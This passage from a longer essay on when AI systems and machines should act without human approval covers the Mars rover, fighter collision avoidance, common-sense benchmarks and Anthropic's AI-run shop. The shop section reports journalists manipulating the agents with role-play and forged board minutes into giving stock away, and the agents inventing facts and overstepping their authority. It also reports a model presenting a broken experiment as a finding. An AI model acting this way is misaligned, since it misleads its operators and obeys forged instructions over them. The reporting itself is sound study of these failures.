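Lenat hoped to cure brittleness by giving a program millions of facts, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a robot could do useful work with hardly any. In the standard design, a robot used its sensors to build a model of the world, planned an action within the model and carried it out. Brooks argued against this design in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation". His robots consisted of layers, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The lower layers worked without the higher ones. No part of the robot held a complete map, but the robot could check its sensors again when it needed to locate a wall. One of these robots, Herbert, roamed the offices of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collecting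 empty drink cans.

*Intelligence without Representation*, a later history with the same title as Brooks's paper, quotes his description of the assumption he rejected, that a robot needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities". It also quotes his complaint that critics thought he opposed every kind of representation.

Brooks's design is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's proposal, which requires the calculation to be a separate step that a person can inspect. A robot like Herbert reacts continuously without producing a plan for anyone to approve, and its owner can only let it run or switch it off. Few people would want more control than that over a robot vacuum cleaner, a product that Brooks's company iRobot began selling in 2002.

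Brooks's approach works when the robot's sensors can pick up the information it needs. Checking a traffic light again doesn't help if it is stuck on red, because a broken red light looks just like a working one. Brooks showed that a good deal of useful behaviour needs no common sense, but a driverless car also has to handle situations that do need it.

### Rovers that drive themselves on Mars

In December 2025 a signal from Earth took about twenty minutes to reach NASA's Perseverance rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. A picture of an obstacle would have taken as long to reach Earth. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the rover's average speed when driving itself as about 93 metres an hour, so it would have gone roughly 60 metres after sending the picture before a reply could arrive.

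Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore plan a day's drive, send the plan and find out later how it went. With earlier rovers, the engineers usually chose the exact path. Curiosity drove only about 6% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Perseverance has better navigation software, AutoNav, which chooses the path between points the engineers set.

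AutoNav analyses pictures of the ground ahead and assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover. It ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slower collision check on only the best few, because the rover's processor is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) adds that the software tests each wheel separately against the height of the ground, and that people mark areas for the rover to stay inside or avoid. When it can't find a safe path quickly, the rover stops while it calculates. The engineers kept close control of navigation for the first 64 Martian days before they began to rely mainly on AutoNav, which is the kind of gradual handover Karnofsky had in mind.

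Maimone and colleagues report that, up to 11 December 2025, the rover covered 75% of its distance in the mode that steers round obstacles and 23% following a path sent from Earth, regardless of what its cameras showed. They also repeat NASA's usual figure, that more than 90% of the driving has been autonomous, which probably relies on a looser definition of autonomy. Both the 75% and the 90% are far above Curiosity's share.

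The rover has also covered ground quickly. On 19 June 2025 it drove 412 metres, all but 9 of them in the obstacle-avoiding mode. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October 2026 the rover broke the record for distance driven on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) puts the total at 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years. Opportunity, the previous record holder, took almost fifteen years to drive that far. Maimone and colleagues credit Perseverance's pace to both self-driving and a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites.

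The rover still needs people to judge when it can safely drive without its usual protection. It measures its movement by tracking features in successive pictures, and in late 2024 it had to cross 75 metres of ground with few features to track. Tracking failed 34 times there, which was 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025, and the first two drives across it ended early. The engineers knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, so they switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. On the next drive, the failures continued for 26 metres, until the ground became more varied.

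The fourth of the five premises in the argument for withholding autonomy was false here, because the rover detected that something was wrong. It couldn't work out what to do, but it could safely wait for people who could. Those people also make mistakes. They expected one slope to be an easy climb, but the ground was so loose that the wheels slipped and many drives ended early.

For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, the engineers delegated part of their route planning to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. They gave it orbital images and what they had learned over years of driving. Claude built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised it, and wrote the commands. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the plan themselves. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of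 sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so they divided the route into shorter segments there. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", but that description is fair only for the first draft.

AutoNav was an agent in Karnofsky's sense, but Claude was a tool, because people approved Claude's plan before the rover moved. The signal delay makes a human check impossible only for decisions the rover makes after the plan has left Earth. Before that, a check takes only the engineers' time, and they expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes.

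### A fighter jet that takes control from its pilot

Fighter pilots are close enough to see danger but can't always respond to it. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, hard turns can make them black out or lose their sense of direction, and an overloaded pilot may fixate on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to "controlled flight into terrain", meaning flying a working aircraft into the ground.

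The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system does nothing until the path is about to come too close to the ground, then takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. If it activated earlier, it would interfere with pilots flying low on purpose, and they would soon want to switch it off.

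The pilot can override Auto GCAS but, as Defence Blog notes, doesn't need to do anything for it to work. This puts the pilot on the loop. If the system required approval first, the pilots who needed it most would be unable to give it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. One of the pilots, a trainee from an allied country, lost consciousness in an F-16 and later met the squadron that had tested the system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The counts come from organisations with an interest in the system's success, but an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly crash without it. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes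 is an estimate and deserves less weight.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were heading for each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and, if two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich was working two stations alone, with some equipment out of service, and noticed the danger late.

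The controller told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The airliner's crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS had no common sense, but it took into account the instruction it had given the other crew, which the controller did not know. The airliner's crew had some reason to obey the controller, since controllers normally direct traffic and the guidance on conflicts between TCAS and controllers was inconsistent. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

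The accident is weaker evidence for autonomy than it first appears, because TCAS only advised the crew, who did the flying, and the new rule still relies on a crew to act. It is much better evidence that adding human judgement can do harm, since an overseer who has less information than the machine may replace a good decision with a fatal one.

### When a human check pays

A human check can prevent an error or cause one, and it always costs something. The following test is an illustration of how to weigh these effects, and leaves out a good deal. A check pays when

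p × q × L > (1 − p) × w × M + c

- p is the share of the system's decisions that are errors.
- q is the chance that the reviewer catches an error.
- L is the cost of an error that gets through.
- w is the chance that the reviewer wrongly blocks a good decision.
- M is the cost of blocking one.
- c is the cost of the check itself.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per decision. The right side is the average harm the check does to good decisions, plus the resources needed to carry it out.

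Suppose a system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, each error costs $10,000, the reviewer never blocks a good decision, and a check costs 50 cents. The left side is then $10 × q, so the check is worth its cost if the reviewer catches more than 5% of errors. Even a poor reviewer might manage that, but the result is sensitive to these assumptions.

| Change to the first example | q must exceed |
|---|---|
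| None | 5% |
| An error costs $1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| The system makes one error in 10,000 decisions | 50% |
| The reviewer blocks 1% of good decisions, at $20 each | 7% |
| The reviewer blocks 5% of good decisions, at $200 each | Over 100%, so the check never pays |

The third row illustrates Branwen's market argument with numbers. As a system improves, a reviewer has to be better to be worth paying, until no reviewer is good enough. The second row illustrates the reply that high stakes can justify a check that rarely finds anything. Auto GCAS resembles the last row, because if it needed approval from an unconscious pilot, w would be 1 and M would be the pilot's life.

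The formula treats p as a single number, but a brittle system makes most of its errors in unfamiliar cases. Suppose that 1% of cases are unfamiliar, and that the system errs in 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. It still makes about one error in 1,000 decisions overall. With the other numbers from the first example, checking unfamiliar cases is worthwhile if q is above 0.1%, while checking familiar ones is worthwhile only if q is above 10%. A firm whose reviewer catches 7% of errors should therefore have them check only the unfamiliar cases, if there is a way to identify those cases.

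It is also unlikely that q stays the same when p changes. A reviewer who sees an error every ten minutes has a reason to pay attention, and one who sees an error every ten weeks may stop looking. (Studies of permission prompts in coding agents give some measured values of q.)

### Bounded settings and human control

All three systems deal with a narrower range of situations than a street presents. Almost nothing on Mars moves, as IEEE Spectrum points out, so a rock stays where the rover last detected it. Auto GCAS detects one danger and performs one manoeuvre, and TCAS chooses mainly between up and down. Dennett's principle already permits machines like these, and Brachman and Levesque would probably exempt them along with chess programs.

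This reply is largely right, but a bounded setting can still be unfamiliar. Mars is mostly uncharted at the scale of a rover's wheel, and Masahiro Ono, who helped develop the navigation software, calls this "enormous uncertainty" the major challenge. The rover can cope because it can nearly always stop and wait. A jet can't stop, but pulling up is nearly always right when the ground is seconds away. A driverless taxi often can't safely stop and wait, and often has no single response that is nearly always right.

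An agent that pays invoices can stop and wait for approval even more easily than a rover can. A supplier can wait an hour for $4,000, so neither distance nor speed is a reason to let the agent pay by itself. The remaining reason is that the company has too few clerks, or doesn't want to pay for more. A rover would hardly move if it waited for approval at every rock, but for many office agents autonomy just saves money, and the company can compare that saving with the likely losses.

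The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman questions whether more automation has to mean less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he treats the two as separate scales and argues that a good design can score high on both, whereas on Feng and colleagues' five levels the user's role shrinks as the agent's grows. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to take it. Perseverance fits this model fairly well. Its engineers no longer steer it round each rock, but they choose where it goes, mark the areas it must avoid, and can change its safety rules for a single drive.

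People who set a system's goals and limits still can't stop a particular wrong turn forty minutes away. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, must act too fast for a person to intervene. People can control those only beforehand, by testing them and deciding when they may act, and afterwards, by studying what they did. That is practical for a device with one job but much harder for a general-purpose agent, because its users keep giving it jobs it hasn't been tested on.

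## Tests of common sense, from Winograd schemas to ARC-AGI-3

The argument for withholding autonomy applies only to systems that lack common sense, so it matters whether current systems lack it. Hector Levesque, Brachman's co-author, proposed a test of common sense in 2010. Language models passed it in 2019 and have since passed harder ones. Yet in early 2026, many still advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash.

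### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained such a pair. The best-known example starts with this sentence:

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large."

Here "it" refers to the trophy. If you replace "large" with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Readers hardly notice making this choice, but it seems to depend on knowing that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small. In the test, a program gets one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to choose between the two nouns.

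The random choice was a defence against simple tricks, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would pick the suitcase both times, so it would be right about "small" and wrong about "large". Over many schemas, it would do no better than chance. Any trick that relies only on the words the two sentences share fails in the same way. The word that changes could still give the answer away, so Levesque wrote rules to prevent that. One rule excludes a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. Another excludes a pair about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

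Sentences that meet all the rules are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three pairs an hour. They were also hard for the programs of the time. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six entries got 58% of 60 similar pronoun problems right.

Large language models then quickly approached human accuracy on the test. Researchers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, then on pronoun problems. One system got 72.5% of the original 273 sentences right in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% in November. People get about 95%.

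### Hidden cues in the data

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who reported the 90.1% score in *WinoGrande*, suspected that models were getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. Other researchers had already found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the original 273 sentences. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can answer correctly without understanding the accident.

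Sakaguchi and colleagues set out to build a larger test without such cues. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions, and other workers checked them and accepted 53,000. An algorithm then looked for cues that people had missed:

1. A language model called RoBERTa, trained on 6,000 of the questions, turned each of the others into a list of numbers. The researchers discarded the 6,000.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. Each classifier predicted the answers to the questions outside its sample.
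3. If at least 75% of the predictions for a question were right, it probably contained a cue. They deleted up to 500 of the most predictable questions and started again, stopping when a round found fewer than 500.

This left 12,282 questions. One of the deleted pairs is about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored some blocks because he found them "exciting" in one question and "dull" in the other. A program can solve it without knowing anything about monkeys or toys, by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. This pattern is useful to a program only because many of the workers unknowingly wrote their questions in the same way.

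On the filtered questions, the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94%. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the filter removed questions that a model of the same kind could answer easily. The questions didn't stay difficult for long. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

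Kocijan and colleagues accept that language models have largely overcome the original challenge, but conclude that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common sense. They cite a study that attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover cues and test material that leaked into the training text. Correcting for these lowered the scores significantly. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice.

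Some objections to the Winograd schema test came long before a machine passed it, so these critics were not changing their standard after the fact. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Another researcher guessed that a smart graduate student would solve it, and the first system to do much better than chance came from Vid Kocijan, who was a graduate student. The critics' objection fits the systems of 2019, which had extra training on pronoun problems, better than it fits today's general-purpose models, which can do thousands of other things.

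### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In early 2026 many of these general-purpose models wrongly answered a much simpler question: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres from your home, should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces answers in which Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking, one of them with a numbered list of reasons why driving such a short way is inefficient. The models responded to the stated distance and missed the unstated need to bring the car, which the paper calls "salience bias". According to *BrainBench* (2026), the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models and most recommended walking.

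The models almost certainly had the fact they needed. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question in which the distance was 100 metres, using six prompts 20 times each.

| What the prompt contained besides the question | Share of answers that said to drive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model | 0% |
| Details of the user's car and where it was parked | 30% |
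| Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| Both the instructions and the details | 95% |
| Everything above | 100% |

The instructions in the fourth row make the model state the user's goal before it answers. Although they don't mention cars, the model then usually works out that the car has to come along. Telling it where the car was parked helped much less. Supplying facts had much the same limitation in Cyc, which held millions of them.

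A follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that this remedy is fragile. With the same instructions and nothing else, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said to drive in 100 trials out of 100. When the researchers put the instructions inside two longer prompts, of the kind that companies use in products, it said so in none of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Seven of the answers to the second prompt mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The other five contained the decisive fact and still failed to give the right advice. (The study scored answers by searching for certain phrases, so it may have misread one or two.)

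These are small experiments with one question, and the models are no longer the newest, but the results still matter for agents. An agent nearly always works from a long prompt that describes its tools, its employer's rules and what has happened so far. A developer who checks a model's common sense with a short question may learn little about how it will behave inside the product.

A single question can't cover common sense. SimpleBench is a broader test, which *BrainBench* describes as covering social intelligence and reasoning about space and time. But even a broad set of questions leaves out a large part of what Brachman and Levesque mean by common sense, because someone else has already noticed the problem and put it into words, and the system only has to answer.

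### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that use no words. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, players get no instructions and aren't told the objective. They make moves and watch the screen to try to work out what the controls do. They then have to guess what counts as winning, plan a way to get there, and change the plan if a later level behaves differently. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

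People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out, frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

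That perfect score came from an adapted setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses it in long games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores in both setups for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and ARC Prize gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra.

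| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. OpenAI noticed the effect of memory in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

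The standard setup is fairer for comparing different companies' models, but the score for the setup people will use is more relevant to decisions about autonomy. The same model can play poorly or almost perfectly depending on the software around it, so a good score reflects the whole agent. If the agent's owner later changes how it stores its memory, the old score may no longer apply.

### Evidence of world models

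A world model represents how an environment works and lets a system predict what its actions will do. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra built such models of games it had never seen. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, which way a hub was pointing and the lengths of moving parts, and listed which control performed each operation.

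This is good evidence against the view that language models only repeat patterns from their training data. Brachman and Levesque complained that a system has nothing to fall back on when its expertise runs out. GPT-6 Astra started these games with no expertise in their rules and worked them out by experiment.

Gary Marcus, a co-author of Kocijan's and a longtime critic of language models, accepts much of this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see a leading model build symbolic world models, which he has advocated for nearly a decade. But he says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble in open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that little is known about how the system works. The notes show that the model can write down a correct set of rules and play by them, which is already a lot, but they don't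 show when it will do so outside a game.

A player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the first move that the rules are unknown, whereas the car at the stuck light treats its situation as familiar, and the difficult step is recognising after some minutes that it isn't. Exploring also does little harm in a game, where a wrong move only slightly lowers the player's efficiency, but an agent with access to a bank account shouldn't press a payment button to find out what it does. The games also deliberately leave out nearly all everyday knowledge, so that having read more gives no advantage. A model could therefore master all of them and still fail to consider that there might be a parade on July 4th.

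However, models have a lot of everyday knowledge from their training, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that they can work out unfamiliar rules. A critic who grants both can still make the narrower claim that models don't reliably combine this knowledge and ability when nothing prompts them to. The car wash results support that claim for models from early 2026, but they are weaker evidence about the newest ones. After using Claude Fable 5.2 extensively, Mollick (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it often works at the level of a human expert, and that its remaining weaknesses are no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations".

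That would be progress, though it could also make human oversight harder. Anyone can see that walking to a car wash is silly, but if the remaining mistakes are subtle, reviewers will need more expertise and time to find them.

### Right answers without the concept

A more general worry is that tests designed for people may not work on machines. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) uses the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the key questions about a concept correctly but doesn't grasp the concept. The term alludes to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. For instance, a model might correctly explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then write one with the wrong number.

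A teacher can test pupils on fractions with ten questions instead of ten thousand because a pupil who misunderstands fractions will very probably miss at least one of the ten. If a model can misunderstand fractions in ways that no pupil would, ten correct answers don't support the conclusion that it understands them. Mancoridis and colleagues report that such failures are pervasive, and argue that researchers therefore need to re-examine widely trusted benchmarks.

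These results are for models from 2025. Newer models may well have fewer gaps of this kind, but the point about exams still applies to them. When a medical student passes an exam, the examiners can assume many abilities they never tested, such as noticing that a patient has stopped breathing. With an AI system, someone has to test those abilities too, or find other evidence for them.

One could reply that having a concept is just being able to use it, so a model that uses it correctly 95% of the time has 95% of it. This is probably a sensible way to think about decisions on autonomy. The problem is then to find the 5% of cases the model gets wrong before the system acts on them, and a test made up only of definitions won't help with that.

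### Tests with real work

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving models actual work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person who handed in such work would have had to revise it.

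One mistake is close to what the sceptics describe. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would first have suspected the experiment. Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games from their behaviour, but it didn't treat this unexpected result as a sign that something had gone wrong.

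Other failures had less to do with common sense. Claude Fable 5.1 packed too much information into a chart, a mistake of taste that many sensible people also make. A model that falls short of Epoch's standard can't yet do those jobs unaided, but it may still have common sense.

A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short on a research group's ordinary work.

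The trend is still clearly upward. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is roughly what Dennett recommended, since Epoch gave a machine one job after it had shown it could do it and kept the rest for people.

### From a score to a decision about autonomy

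Estimating how often a system fails takes more trials than people tend to expect, even on problems just like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 with the best prompt. But a system that fails 3% of the time would also get through 100 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the perfect run can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 invoices a month would get about 300 wrong.

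As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 3/n. Whether a human check is worth its cost can depend on whether a system errs once in 1,000 decisions or once in 10,000. To establish the lower rate, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If 1% of those trials were unfamiliar cases, those 300 trials would show only that the error rate is probably below 1% in the cases that matter most. These estimates also assume that the trials resemble what the agent will meet later.

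Most scores also leave out what a system does when it doesn't know the answer. Imagine two agents that each handle 95 invoices out of 100 correctly. The first stops and asks about the other five, while the second pays them. A test that counts only correct payments gives both agents 95%, but the first can safely have far more freedom. A better test would record how often an agent asks when it should and how often it asks for no good reason, since an agent that asks about everything saves no work. Testers could give the invoice agent its full working prompt and several hundred ordinary invoices, then change a supplier's bank details the day before an urgent bill arrives and see whether it pays.

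## An AI that ran a shop

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. A shopkeeper, unlike someone taking a test, has to notice problems without being told about them. The shop lost money, partly because Claude made mistakes that few human shopkeepers would make.

### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes this first phase, which the company ran with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, was the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and they warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. (Anthropic printed the instructions with a placeholder for the starting balance.)

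Claudius could search the web, change prices and chat on Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. It could use email to order from wholesalers and to hire people from Andon Labs by the hour to restock or inspect the fridge. Asking them questions was free. The email tool couldn't reach the outside world, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

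Claudius decided by itself what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It couldn't pay suppliers directly, so a person could have stopped a purchase, but nobody had to approve a price or a discount.

### The mistakes and their causes

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. When an employee suggested taking orders in advance, it set up a service to do so. Its mistakes were more expensive:

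- A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold them at a loss.
- It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and some goods for nothing, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.
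- For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that it had made up.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer mentioned this.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. It stopped claiming to be a person after noting down an imaginary meeting at which security had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke.

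Anthropic's account gives no total for the loss in dollars. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from the metal cubes.

Most of these errors have more than one cause, but they can be sorted roughly by the main one.

| Error | Main cause | Failure of common sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing up $100 for Irn-Bru | Knowledge not applied | Yes |
| Selling Coke Zero beside a free supply | Knowledge not applied | Yes |
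| Making up a payment account | Missing knowledge | Yes, since it could have asked |
| Selling cubes below cost | Missing tools, because costs were not in view | Partly |
| Discounts for nearly everyone | Eagerness to please | Partly |
| Claiming to wear a blazer | Unknown | Yes |

Claudius certainly had the information that people won't pay for what they can get free, and that software has no body. As with the car wash question, it failed to use that information. The payment account is a little different, because general knowledge couldn't have supplied the right one. Common sense in that case meant recognising that it lacked this information and asking Andon Labs, which it could do for free.

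It is harder to tell whether the discounts show a lack of common sense. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius was pursuing the wrong goal fairly competently, since discounts and free tungsten do please customers. Brachman and Levesque's definition of common sense doesn't specify what the goal should be, so a shopkeeper who puts pleasing customers ahead of staying solvent doesn't necessarily lack it. Claudius's return to discount codes within days of agreeing to drop them is clearer evidence of a lack of common sense, because Brachman and Levesque ask for openness to advice, and Claudius accepted the advice in conversation but soon stopped following it.

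### Better models, a chief executive and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a more successful business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could always see what it had paid for an item, use software to track customers and orders, compare prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would check every purchase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

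Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". It concluded that the shop may have made money despite Cash's management.

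Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to replace a human reviewer with a second AI system, because two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes.

A simple rule was much more useful. Before quoting a price or delivery time for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. With a rule like this, a person supplies the AI with a small piece of common sense, in this case that a sensible shopkeeper checks the cost first. The rule works for requests of that type but doesn't help with surprises that nobody wrote a rule for.

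An Anthropic employee asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Few people know about that law, so missing it is weak evidence of a lack of common sense. When someone reported shoplifting, however, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then offered the person who had reported them a job as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In both cases someone else in the chat noticed and stepped in. This supports the fifth premise of the argument for withholding autonomy, that a human would notice and act in time, though it helped that colleagues were reading the messages for fun.

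### Seventy journalists and a forged board meeting

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote about it in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. According to Futurism, the starting balance was $1,000.

The first version, on the old model, was strict while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

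After a week the newer model took over, with Seymour Cash in charge. For a while it turned down price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced two forged documents, one describing the business as a company devoted to fun and the other presented as minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Cash discussed them with Claudius, accepted them, and made everything free again.

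A new human manager might also believe forged minutes at first, but most would call someone before giving away the stock, just as a sensible clerk calls a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Neither agent checked with anybody outside the conversation.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. That may be part of the explanation, but Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which introduced Andon Labs' simulated version of the shop, found no clear link between breakdowns and when the window filled. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said that this Claudius had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic sells.

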